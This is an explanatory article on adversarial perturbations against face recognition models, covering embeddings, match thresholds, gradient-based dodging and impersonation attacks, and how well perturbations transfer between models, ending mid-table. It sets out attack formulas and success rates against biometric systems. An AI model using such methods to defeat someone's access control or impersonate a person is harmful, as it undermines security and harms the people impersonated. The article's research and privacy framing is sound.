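# Adversarial noise against face recognition: why perturbations that fool one model often fail on another

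## How face recognition compares two photographs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A face recognition model might fail to match the photograph to its subject, or match it to somebody else. Researchers compute the change from the internal workings of one model. When they try the altered photograph on a separately trained model, the effect usually shrinks and often vanishes, though it sometimes survives.

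Whether an attack works on an unfamiliar model matters to both security and privacy researchers. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) test face models against these attacks because banks and border agencies rely on such models, and an attacker rarely has a copy of the one in use. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) alter people's photographs before they are posted online, to keep surveillance systems from indexing them. They also don't know which model will process the pictures.

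### From a photograph to an embedding

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs an employee, Anna, and the system behind it already holds a photograph of her. A detector, itself a neural network, finds the face in the new photograph and marks five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, name MTCNN as the detector behind earlier datasets and RetinaFace as a popular successor. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit at fixed positions on a template, and crops it. This alignment puts the eyes on roughly the same pixels in every photograph. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, know of no deployed system that skips alignment, although much published research on face perturbations skips it, which changes how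 strong a perturbation appears to be.

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used aligned crops of 112 by 112 pixels, and many later models kept that size. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers. The network's main body, called the backbone, turns them into a shorter list called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in ArcFace. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar embeddings. No single number in the embedding represents a simple feature such as the width of the nose. Kim and colleagues describe the embedding as a blend of all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, so it is hard to tell which cues produced a match.

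The system computed an embedding of Anna's first photograph at enrolment and stored it. What remains is to compare two lists of numbers.

### Similarity and the match threshold

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, the product of their lengths, makes the result depend only on direction. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

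As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has three numbers. Anna's stored embedding is (3, 4, 0), her new one is (4, 3, 0) and a stranger's is (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5. The cosine similarity is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 for Anna's two photographs and (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48 for Anna and the stranger. Many systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, so the formula becomes the sum of products. Others use the squared distance between the rescaled embeddings, which equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine similarity.

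The door opens if the similarity exceeds a fixed value called the match threshold. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate, or false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it fails to match. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but locks Anna out more often.

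Engineers set the threshold according to the false acceptance rate they will tolerate. They compute the similarity of many pairs of photographs of different people, then choose a threshold that only the tolerated share of pairs exceeds. With a million pairs and a tolerated rate of one in 10,000, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) sets its thresholds by this kind of count.

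The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, allow a false acceptance rate of at most one in 10,000 for logging in with a biometric and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. They are stricter about false acceptances because a person who is wrongly rejected can usually try again or log in another way. NIST's public test of one-to-one comparison, which covers more than 350 algorithms, uses a stricter default rate of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of genuine pairs in a test on border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. All these false acceptance rates describe strangers who make no effort to deceive the system. NIST advises against relying on a biometric alone partly because the rate does not account for active impersonation.

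The similarity threshold for declaring a match differs from model to model. Yang and colleagues found the best threshold for each of 15 face models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of about 13,000 photographs. Converted to cosines, the thresholds range from 0.16 to 0.46, so a similarity of 0.3 would be a match for one model and a non-match for another. The right threshold also depends on how the photograph is prepared. Ten of the thirteen face-privacy methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed use the same four threshold values, which date from 2021. Those values keep the false acceptance rate near the intended 1% on aligned crops, but the rate rises to between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole, unaligned photographs.

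### One comparison or a search

If someone shows a badge at the door, the system only has to compare their face with the photograph on file for that badge. This one-to-one comparison is verification. Without a badge, the system has to search everyone on file, which is identification. The stored photographs with known names are called the gallery, and the new photograph is called the probe.

In a search, the software computes the probe's embedding and finds the closest gallery embeddings. In slides on one-to-many search, NIST recommends judging accuracy with a threshold for automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in. It contrasts these uses with police investigations after an event. Investigators may want a list of candidates, so Cherepanova and colleagues count whether the right person appears among the 50 closest gallery photographs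 as well as whether that person comes first.

Searching also creates more chances for error. A false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 per comparison would yield an average of 100 false matches in a search of a million strangers. Large systems therefore need much stricter thresholds, and the best models can meet them. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST result in which searches of a 12.4-million-person gallery missed the right person only 0.13% of the time.

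### What the backbone and the head do

A simpler design would treat recognition as classification, with one output for each name on a fixed list. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls this a closed-set system, because everyone it has to recognise is already in the training data. If Anna got a new colleague, the company would have to retrain the system. An open-set system outputs embeddings, which are then compared, so it also works for people who were not in the training data. The company could enrol the new colleague with one photograph. However, this design may be less secure, since *FACESEC* tested five systems and found the open-set ones more vulnerable to several types of attack.

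Open-set models nevertheless learn by classifying. During training, the backbone feeds into a second component, the head, which consists of a final layer and a loss, the formula that measures how wrong the output is. The layer holds one direction for each person in the training set (up to 85,000 people in Deng and colleagues' main comparisons). In modern heads, the score for a person is the cosine between that person's direction and the photograph's embedding. Training adjusts the backbone and head together so that the right person scores highest. Engineers then discard the head, because it can only score people in the training set, and Anna isn't one of them.

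With the ordinary softmax loss, a photograph counts as correctly classified once the right person's score is ahead, however narrowly. This is enough for a closed list of names, but it leaves each person's embeddings too loosely grouped for comparing people outside the list. ArcFace and CosFace, two widely used heads, fix this by lowering the right person's score during training. Let θ be the angle between a photograph's embedding and the direction that represents the person it shows. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang et al., 2018) subtracts a margin *m* from the cosine, giving cos θ − *m*. ArcFace adds the margin to the angle, giving cos(θ + *m*).

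If a photograph's embedding is 60 degrees from the correct person's direction, its score without a margin is 0.5. CosFace with a margin of 0.35 lowers the score to 0.15, and ArcFace with a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) lowers it to 0.02. The lowered score can fall below other people's scores that it would otherwise have exceeded, so training keeps moving the embedding towards the correct person's direction until that person's score is the highest even with the margin. The margin applies only in training.

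Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the margin using the same backbone and training photographs. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the average angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of its subject's embeddings was 34 degrees without a margin and 28 degrees with ArcFace. On AgeDB-30, a test with large age gaps between photographs, accuracy was 92.3% with ordinary softmax, 94.6% with CosFace and 95.2% with ArcFace.

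The backbone and head can be chosen separately. Cherepanova and colleagues trained four backbones with each of the two heads, producing eight models from the same collection of photographs. A model's backbone design alone does not determine its threshold. Five of the models that Yang and colleagues tested have the same backbone design but different losses, and their thresholds range from 0.22 for CosFace to 0.46 for AM-Softmax, even though these two losses both subtract a margin from the cosine.

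### Backbones in current use

Most face models still have convolutional backbones, as You, Li and colleagues acknowledge in *LVFace* (2025) while arguing for an alternative. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels and its later layers combine those responses. The usual choice is IResNet, a version of the general-purpose ResNet adapted to small face crops. IResNet50 has 44 million adjustable weights and IResNet101 has 65 million, according to Kim and colleagues. MobileFaceNet, a convolutional network for phones, is about 60 times smaller than a 100-layer IResNet and scores 99.55% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 99.83% for the larger network. Parlayıcı and colleagues (2026) experiment on four standard test networks, all convolutional: IR152 and IRSE50 from the ResNet family, MobileFace, and the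 older FaceNet.

The alternative is the vision transformer, which cuts the face into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on. With patches 8 pixels wide, a 112-pixel crop becomes 196 patches. Kim and colleagues list SwinFace and KP-RPE among the face models of this type; KP-RPE also uses the positions of the facial landmarks. A mid-sized transformer, ViT Base, has 115 million weights and processes 640 faces a second on a consumer graphics card, less than half the speed of IResNet50. Transformers also need more training data. At ByteDance, You and colleagues reduced this difficulty by training their model, LVFace, in three stages, and in March 2025 it took first place in an ongoing public competition on recognising masked faces. Kim and colleagues see no single best architecture. For either kind, developers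 can start with a backbone already trained on general photographs instead of training from scratch.

### Gradients and the vocabulary of attacks

Everything between the pixels and the similarity score is arithmetic, so it is possible to calculate how a slight change to any of the 37,632 input numbers would affect the similarity. Suppose Anna's new photograph has a similarity of 0.7000 to the stored one, and raising the red value of one cheek pixel by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, lowers the similarity to 0.6998. The rate of change for that value is −0.0002 per step. The gradient is the list of these rates for all 37,632 input numbers.

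Nobody has to try the pixels one at a time. If *a* is the new embedding and *b* the stored one, both of length 1, the rate for a pixel value *x* is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(a,b)}{\partial x} = \sum_n b_n \frac{\partial a_n}{\partial x}$$

To find how a small change in a pixel affects the similarity score, one calculates how it changes each entry of the new embedding, multiplies each change by the matching entry of the stored embedding, and adds the results. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient for every pixel in one backward pass. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant of it to map the areas that made two faces match or fail to match. Maps made from raw gradients are noisy, which *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*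 (2024) attributes partly to gradients that vary sharply with very small changes in the image. A gradient is reliable only for images close to the photograph it was computed from, and it describes only the model that produced it.

An attacker uses the same list to decide how to change each pixel. In a dodging attack, the altered photograph no longer matches its own subject. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and Anna's similarity drops from 0.7 to 0.2, the door stays shut. In an impersonation attack, the altered photograph matches a chosen other person. If a visitor's altered picture reaches 0.4 against Anna's stored embedding, the door opens. Dodging has to end below the threshold and impersonation above it, so a threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

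The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the one whose gradients the attacker uses, for example a face model downloaded from a public repository. The target model is the one on which the altered photograph has to work, here the model behind Anna's door. If the attacker computes the change from a full copy of the door's model, source and target are the same and the attack is called white-box. A change transfers if it was computed on the downloaded model but also fools the door's model, whose gradients the attacker never had. Tong and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees transfer, and that some transferred perturbations succeed only at a low rate.

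## Computing a perturbation from one model's gradients

Suppose an attacker has a full copy of the model behind Anna's door. Let *x* be a photograph and δ the change the attacker adds to it, a list of 37,632 numbers, one for each colour value. The altered photograph is *x* + δ and its embedding is *f*(*x* + δ), where *f* is the function the network computes from pixels to embedding.

With no limit on δ, the attacker could paste in a different face, so researchers cap the change. The usual cap, the perturbation budget ε, applies to each colour value separately. On the scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8, often written as 8/255, lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. Some experiments instead cap the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which allows a large change to a few pixels if the others barely change.

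### The two objectives

To dodge, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the photograph least similar to its subject's own stored embedding:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, b_{\text{own}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

To impersonate, the attacker starts from their own photograph and looks for the change that makes it most similar to the chosen person's stored embedding:

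$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, b_{\text{other}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

Yang and colleagues write both objectives with squared distance instead of similarity, so dodging maximises the objective and impersonation minimises it, but this doesn't change the solutions. Neither formula includes the match threshold. The attacker moves the similarity as far as the budget allows, and the attack succeeds if the similarity crosses the threshold.

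Experiments differ in which photograph supplies the stored embedding. Yang and colleagues use a different picture of the same person, as at Anna's door. *AuraMask* (2026), a project on image filters that hinder face recognition, assumes that someone photographs a person in public and tries to match the picture to an altered profile photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues compare the altered photograph with the unaltered original. The similarity then starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so an attack has to start from a slightly shifted copy.

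Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong answer and searched for the smallest change to an image that produced it. They made the image classifier AlexNet label a range of ordinary pictures as ostriches, with changes that people could hardly see. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already used gradient-based attacks to evade several widely used kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues used a slow general-purpose optimiser, which faster methods soon replaced.

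### How backpropagation reaches the pixels

All of these methods need the gradient of the similarity, which backpropagation computes by working backwards through the network. It starts with the rates for the rescaled embedding, which are the entries of the stored embedding. The software then moves back one layer at a time, using the intermediate values it saved when computing the embedding to work out how strongly each layer's outputs respond to its inputs. For each input, it multiplies these responses by the rates already found for the outputs and adds up the results, which gives the rates for the layer before.

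Suppose a pixel value affects the similarity through only two intermediate values, A and B. Raising the pixel by 1 raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.2. The similarity rises by 0.01 for each unit of A and by 0.03 for each unit of B. The rate for the pixel is then 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.03 = −0.001. In a real network, a pixel affects the similarity through a huge number of routes, but neighbouring pixels share most of them, so a single backward pass is enough to compute the rate for every pixel.

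Unlike training, an attack leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the photograph.

### The one-step sign method

Let *s*(*x*) be the similarity and *g* its gradient. For a small change, the similarity follows approximately a straight line:

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each colour value contributes one term to the sum, and no term depends on another, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ separately. Where the gradient is positive, lowering the value lowers the similarity, and the best choice is to lower it by the full budget. Where the gradient is negative, the best choice is to raise it by the full budget. The solution uses only the signs:

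$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

The similarity should fall by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For impersonation, the attacker uses the gradient of the similarity to the other person and drops the minus sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per photograph.

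Consider a photograph with only four pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Its similarity to the stored photograph is 0.38 and the threshold is 0.30, so it matches. The gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the budget is 0.1. The best change is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and its effect on the similarity is

$$-0.06-0.03-0.02-0.01=-0.12$$

The similarity falls to 0.26 and the match fails. The first pixel accounts for half of the drop, but changing it alone would leave the similarity at 0.32, which is still a match. A second model would generally have a different gradient for the same four pixels.

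The sign method changes every pixel by the full budget, even the fourth, which has little effect. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) instead divides the gradient by its largest entry, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. *FAME* (2026) also describes this scaling. In the example, a proportional change that moves the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the similarity by only 0.083. The sign method is better when the budget limits each pixel separately, but the proportional method would be better if the budget limited the overall length of the change. At the same length as the sign change, a proportional change would lower the similarity by 0.141, but it would move the first pixel by 0.17.

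The figure of 0.26 is a straight-line approximation. The slope changes as the pixels change, so the true similarity could be above the threshold. For logistic regression, a simple classifier built on one weighted sum, the sign method gives exactly the most damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

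Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. The networks it examined consist of many linear pieces, and the path crossed a large number of them. Sign-method directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the explanation. The sign method can still work because it only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay correct along the path.

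### Why many tiny changes add up

If the average size of a gradient entry is *m* and there are *n* colour values, the predicted change in similarity is ε*mn*. To lower Anna's similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 with ε set to one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the average entry has to be 0.4 / 37,632, or about 0.00001. Changing a single value by one step therefore has a negligible effect on average, but the effects add up because all 37,632 values move in the direction that lowers the similarity.

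Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect because some of its changes raise the similarity and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. If every gradient entry has the same size, the typical effect of random changes of plus or minus ε grows with √*n*, and √*n* is about 194 here. Noise as strong as the perturbation that lowered Anna's similarity by 0.4 would typically shift it by about 0.002. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives a similar square-root rule for linear classifiers with random weights, and the rule's predictions also held for deep image classifiers.

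Szegedy and colleagues had compared computed perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misread every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to people, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

In the formula ε*mn*, doubling the number of pixels doubles the result only if *m* stays the same, and in practice the individual gradients tend to shrink as inputs are added. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, going from a 112-pixel crop to a 224-pixel crop quadruples the number of values and doubles the vulnerability. *The Role of Input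 Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested trained networks on image collections that differed only in resolution. The average squared change needed for a wrong answer fell about fifteenfold between the lowest resolution, 64, and the highest, 400. The paper does not establish whether the geometry of large inputs, the structure of real images or the networks themselves are responsible.

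### Repeating the step

Since the slope changes along the way, an attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new photograph and step again. With a step size α smaller than the budget, each round of a dodging attack computes

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

Clipping keeps the total change to each colour value within the budget and the value itself between 0 and 255. If a value was 120 and the budget is 8, it has to stay between 112 and 128, so a step that takes it to 129 ends at 128. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the allowed set, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method the standard test of a model's robustness. Later variants add momentum or random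 transformations so that the perturbation depends less on the model used to compute it.

The repeated steps may not find the best possible change. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small object photographs. For each of five images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at clearly different perturbations, often almost at right angles to one another, but the classifier's loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. One photograph therefore seems to have many perturbations that work about equally well on the source model, so their effect on that model gives little help in choosing one that would also fool another model.

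On face models, repeating the gradient step reduces the perturbation budget an attacker needs. With full access to each model, Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest budget that worked on each pair of photographs. For dodging on ArcFace, the median was 1.97 on the 0 to 255 scale with the one-step method and 1.53 with the repeated one. For their ResNet50 model, it fell from 2.64 to 1.59. Across all 15 models, the repeated method's median for dodging ranged from 1.06 to 1.78. Changes this small are very hard to see. Transfer tests use much larger budgets. Yang and colleagues allow 8, and Parlayıcı and colleagues try values from 8 to 32.

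An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding matters when perturbations are this small. Rozsa and colleagues keep fractional values while computing the steps, but round the image before checking whether it fools the system.

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, the repeated method needed a smaller budget for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 models, although they describe impersonation as generally harder. The thresholds probably explain this. ArcFace's threshold was equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.28, and photographs of two unrelated people usually have a similarity near 0, so impersonation had to raise it by only about 0.28. Two pictures of the same person may start much further above the threshold, so dodging may have to change the similarity more.

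### Class labels and embeddings

Early attacks on face recognition targeted classifiers with a fixed list of names. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that could name 2,622 celebrities. Their dodging attack raised the classification loss for the correct name, and their impersonation attack lowered the loss for a chosen name. When they could change the whole face, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 steps per pixel.

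This approach is poorly suited to the open-set system at Anna's door, which has no output for her. An attacker who still has the head could use as a stand-in whichever person in the training set scores highest for Anna's photograph. But moving a visitor's picture towards the stand-in does not necessarily move it towards Anna. An attack on embeddings avoids this problem by comparing the visitor's picture with Anna's directly, and it needs no head.

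Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, compared attacks on embeddings with attacks on labels. They trained the same backbone on four face datasets, computed impersonation attacks on each model and tried them on the other three. With the repeated method, attacking embeddings worked better in all twelve combinations. In the most favourable combination, it succeeded for 66% of pairs, compared with 32% for attacking labels. They suggest that different models' embeddings have more in common than their long lists of training identities.

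Embeddings also seem easier to attack when the attacker has the model itself. Rozsa and colleagues used one network both to classify 2,622 people and to produce embeddings, which they compared with each person's average embedding. They then altered photographs of twelve people to impersonate each of the 2,622. Against the classifier, each of the twelve had 41 to 45 targets that the attack failed to reach within 500 steps, and they concluded that the embedding systems were less robust. They tested only one older network, but Tong and colleagues' later comparison of open-set and closed-set systems points the same way.

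### Ordinary image damage and visible patches

Blur and heavy compression can also stop a photograph from matching, but they aren't computed from a model's gradients. *OODFace* (2024) tests face recognition under common corruptions and changes in appearance, and treats them separately from adversarial perturbations. A model that handles blur well may still fail on a much fainter change computed from its gradients. Spoofing is also different from an adversarial perturbation. In one attack covered by *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), someone holds a printed photograph or a video of Anna up to the camera. The camera sees her real face, so the model can be right to identify it as hers.

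Attackers also use gradients to compute visible patches, but they may change a small area as much as they like and must leave the rest of the picture alone. Tong and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of attack, in which the change is multiplied by a mask that is 1 where changes are allowed and 0 elsewhere. For faint noise, the mask allows changes to the whole picture and the budget is 8 out of 255, while for stickers on the cheeks and forehead, it allows changes to about 20% of the picture and the budget is the full 255.

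Sharif and colleagues used patches because printing distorts faint noise too much for it to work. Printing and scanning a perturbation altered it by an average of 22.9 steps per pixel, far more than the 1.7 steps of the noise itself. They therefore restricted the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and favoured smooth patterns in printable colours. They also optimised each pattern over many photographs of the wearer, so that it would still work after small changes in pose. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of a camera, and each avoided recognition in at least 80% of images, although one of them needed larger frames against one of the two networks. Impersonation was much less reliable, with success rates between 16% and 100% depending on the wearer and the target.

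A patch can also make its wearer match a chosen target without hiding the wearer's own identity. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a patch raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48 on FaceNet, while the similarity to the wearer's own identity fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. With a threshold of 0.4, a photograph with these average scores would match both people.

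## Measuring whether a perturbation transfers

Researchers compute a perturbation for each of many photographs, test the perturbed photographs on the target model, and report the share that fool it, known as the attack success rate. This rate depends on which photographs they include and what they count as fooling the model.

### What the attack success rate counts

Let *C*ₜ be the set of photographs that the target model *t* judges correctly before anyone alters them, and let δᵢ be the perturbation computed for photograph *xᵢ* on the source model *s*. The success rate from source to target is

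$$\text{ASR}_{s\to t}=\frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{i\in C_t}\mathbf{1}\big[\,t\ \text{misjudges}\ x_i+\delta_i\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for each photograph the target now gets wrong and 0 for each one it still gets right. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, define the rate this way for models that tell genuine face images from AI-generated ones, but the definition also works for face recognition. For dodging, *C*ₜ contains the photographs that the target matches to their own subject, and the attack succeeds when the perturbation breaks that match. For impersonation, *C*ₜ contains the photographs that the target does not match to the chosen person, and the attack succeeds when the perturbation makes them match.

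Leaving out photographs that the target model already got wrong separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary errors. Suppose a model fails to match 100 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and fails on 280 after the attack, including the same 100. The overall failure rate is 28%, but the attack caused only 180 of those failures. Leaving out the original 100 gives 180 / 900 = 20%. If researchers counted all failures, an inaccurate model would seem easy to attack even when the perturbation did nothing.

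Papers differ in which images they count when calculating a transfer rate. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses only ImageNet photographs that every model in the test recognises, so all targets are tested on the same images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) divides by all altered images, including those that failed to fool the source. One of the rates in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) divides only by the images that did fool the source. This last choice changes the rate most when the attack is weak. If 300 of 900 perturbations fool the source and 60 of those 300 also fool the target, the rate is 20% of the successful perturbations but 6.7% of the total. The 20% figure is useful for judging whether two models share a weakness, but it overstates an attacker's chances with an arbitrary photograph.

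### Budget and threshold

The same attack can appear to transfer almost never or almost always, depending on the perturbation budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed dodging perturbations on three of their four standard face models, using the repeated sign method with momentum, and tested them on the fourth, then averaged the results over all four choices of test model. On whole, unaligned photographs, the success rate was 3.2% with a budget of 8 out of 255, 59.6% with 16 and 96.3% with 32.

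The match threshold can change the result even when the altered files stay the same. In another of their tests, the success rate was 43.5% with thresholds set for a 10% false acceptance rate, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. A lower false acceptance rate requires a higher threshold, which makes dodging easier.

For impersonation, thresholds that are too low have the reverse effect and raise the measured success rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published methods that hide the perturbation in makeup. With the commonly reused thresholds, which are too low for whole photographs, the methods succeeded in 30.2% and 31.6% of attempts. With thresholds that held false acceptances at 1%, the rates fell to 14.1% and 14.7%.

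### Dodging and impersonation can come apart

An ordinary image classifier gives each image one label, so an attack that produces a chosen wrong label also removes the right one. In face verification, one photograph can match two people at once, so an attack can make it match a chosen person while it still matches the person it shows.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, computed impersonation perturbations on MobileFace and checked whether the altered photographs still matched the person they really showed. On MobileFace, 99.2% no longer matched. On other models, impersonation succeeded in 25.6% of cases on average, but only 2.2% of the photographs no longer matched the real person on IR152, and 18.2% on FaceNet.

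The perturbation's weaker effect on an unfamiliar model can explain this. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a visitor's photograph starts with a similarity of 1 to the unaltered original and 0.05 to Anna. On the source model, the perturbation might change these to 0.2 and 0.8, so the photograph matches only Anna. On the target model, it might change them only to 0.6 and 0.35, so the photograph matches both.

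People who alter their photos for privacy mainly want to avoid being recognised. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) therefore argues for judging privacy tools by how well they prevent recognition (dodging). It adds that impersonation is easier to abuse, because the user chooses whom the system mistakes them for.

### Similarity shifts and search ranks

A success rate does not measure how far the similarity moved. With a threshold of 0.3, a drop from 0.90 to 0.35 counts as a failure, while a drop from 0.31 to 0.29 counts as a success.

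Success rates can hide a steady effect. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered photographs twice, once as whole images and once as aligned crops. Alignment raised the average similarity to the original by a nearly constant amount: 0.030 at a budget of 8, 0.037 at 16 and 0.028 at 32. But the dodging success rate fell by 2.7, 22.2 and 5.2 percentage points respectively. The drop was small at a budget of 8 because there was hardly any success to lose, and at 32 because most photographs were too far below the threshold for the difference to matter.

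Parlayıcı and colleagues recommend reporting the change in similarity, which needs no threshold. This measure doesn't show how many people a system would fail to recognise, and the same change can mean different things on different models. On aligned crops, similarities between different people had a standard deviation of 0.16 on FaceNet but only 0.06 on a newer model with a ResNet-50 backbone. A shift of 0.1 is therefore less than one standard deviation on FaceNet but more than one and a half on the newer model.

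Searches require other measures, such as rank-1 accuracy (the share of probes for which the right person comes first) and rank-50 accuracy (the share for which that person is among the 50 closest). Neither requires a threshold, but both depend on how many photographs the gallery holds and who appears in them.

Rank-1 and rank-50 accuracy can give very different results for the same perturbation. Cherepanova and colleagues tested Fawkes, an earlier privacy tool, on their eight face models. It lowered rank-1 accuracy from about 96% to between 71% and 78%, but rank-50 accuracy stayed at about 97%. Fawkes would sometimes stop a system that accepts only the closest match, but it would hardly hinder an investigator who looks through 50 candidates.

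### The LowKey matrix

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested their tool, LowKey, on every combination of source and target among these eight models. The backbones are either ordinary ResNets (RN) or the version adapted to faces (IR), with 50 or 152 layers, and the heads are ArcFace (A) or CosFace (C). All eight models were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which contains over five million photographs of more than 85,000 people.

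The test gallery combined photographs from FaceScrub, which has over 100,000 photographs of 530 known people, with a million distractor photographs. Cherepanova and colleagues chose 100 of the known people, altered all their gallery photographs using one source model at a time, and then searched the gallery with unaltered probes of the same people. With unaltered gallery photographs, rank-50 accuracy was about 97% on every model. The table gives the rank-50 accuracy after the attack, in percent, with source models in rows and target models in columns. A low number means the attack succeeded.

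| | IR-50A | IR-152A | IR-50C | IR-152C | RN-50A | RN-152A | RN-50C | RN-152C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-50A | 0.4 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
| IR-152A | 9.9 | 0.1 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| IR-50C | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 23.1 | 31.4 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| IR-152C | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| RN-50A | 26.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 13.3 | 24.2 |
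| RN-152A | 16.8 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 28.2 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| RN-50C | 33.8 | 41.1 | 36.5 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 21.1 |
| RN-152C | 14.8 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 24.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.5 |

The diagonal holds the white-box results, which average 0.4%. The average rises to 12% on other models in the source's family and 31% on models in the other family. The perturbations lose much of their effect when the family changes, but they still remove about two thirds of the correct recognitions.

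The apparent size of the failure again depends on the measure and the strength of the attack. The next table gives the same three averages for rank-1 accuracy, for a weaker version of the attack with a higher penalty on visible changes, and for a second set of photographs, UMDFaces.

| Target | Rank-50 | Rank-1 | Weaker attack, rank-50 | UMDFaces, rank-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
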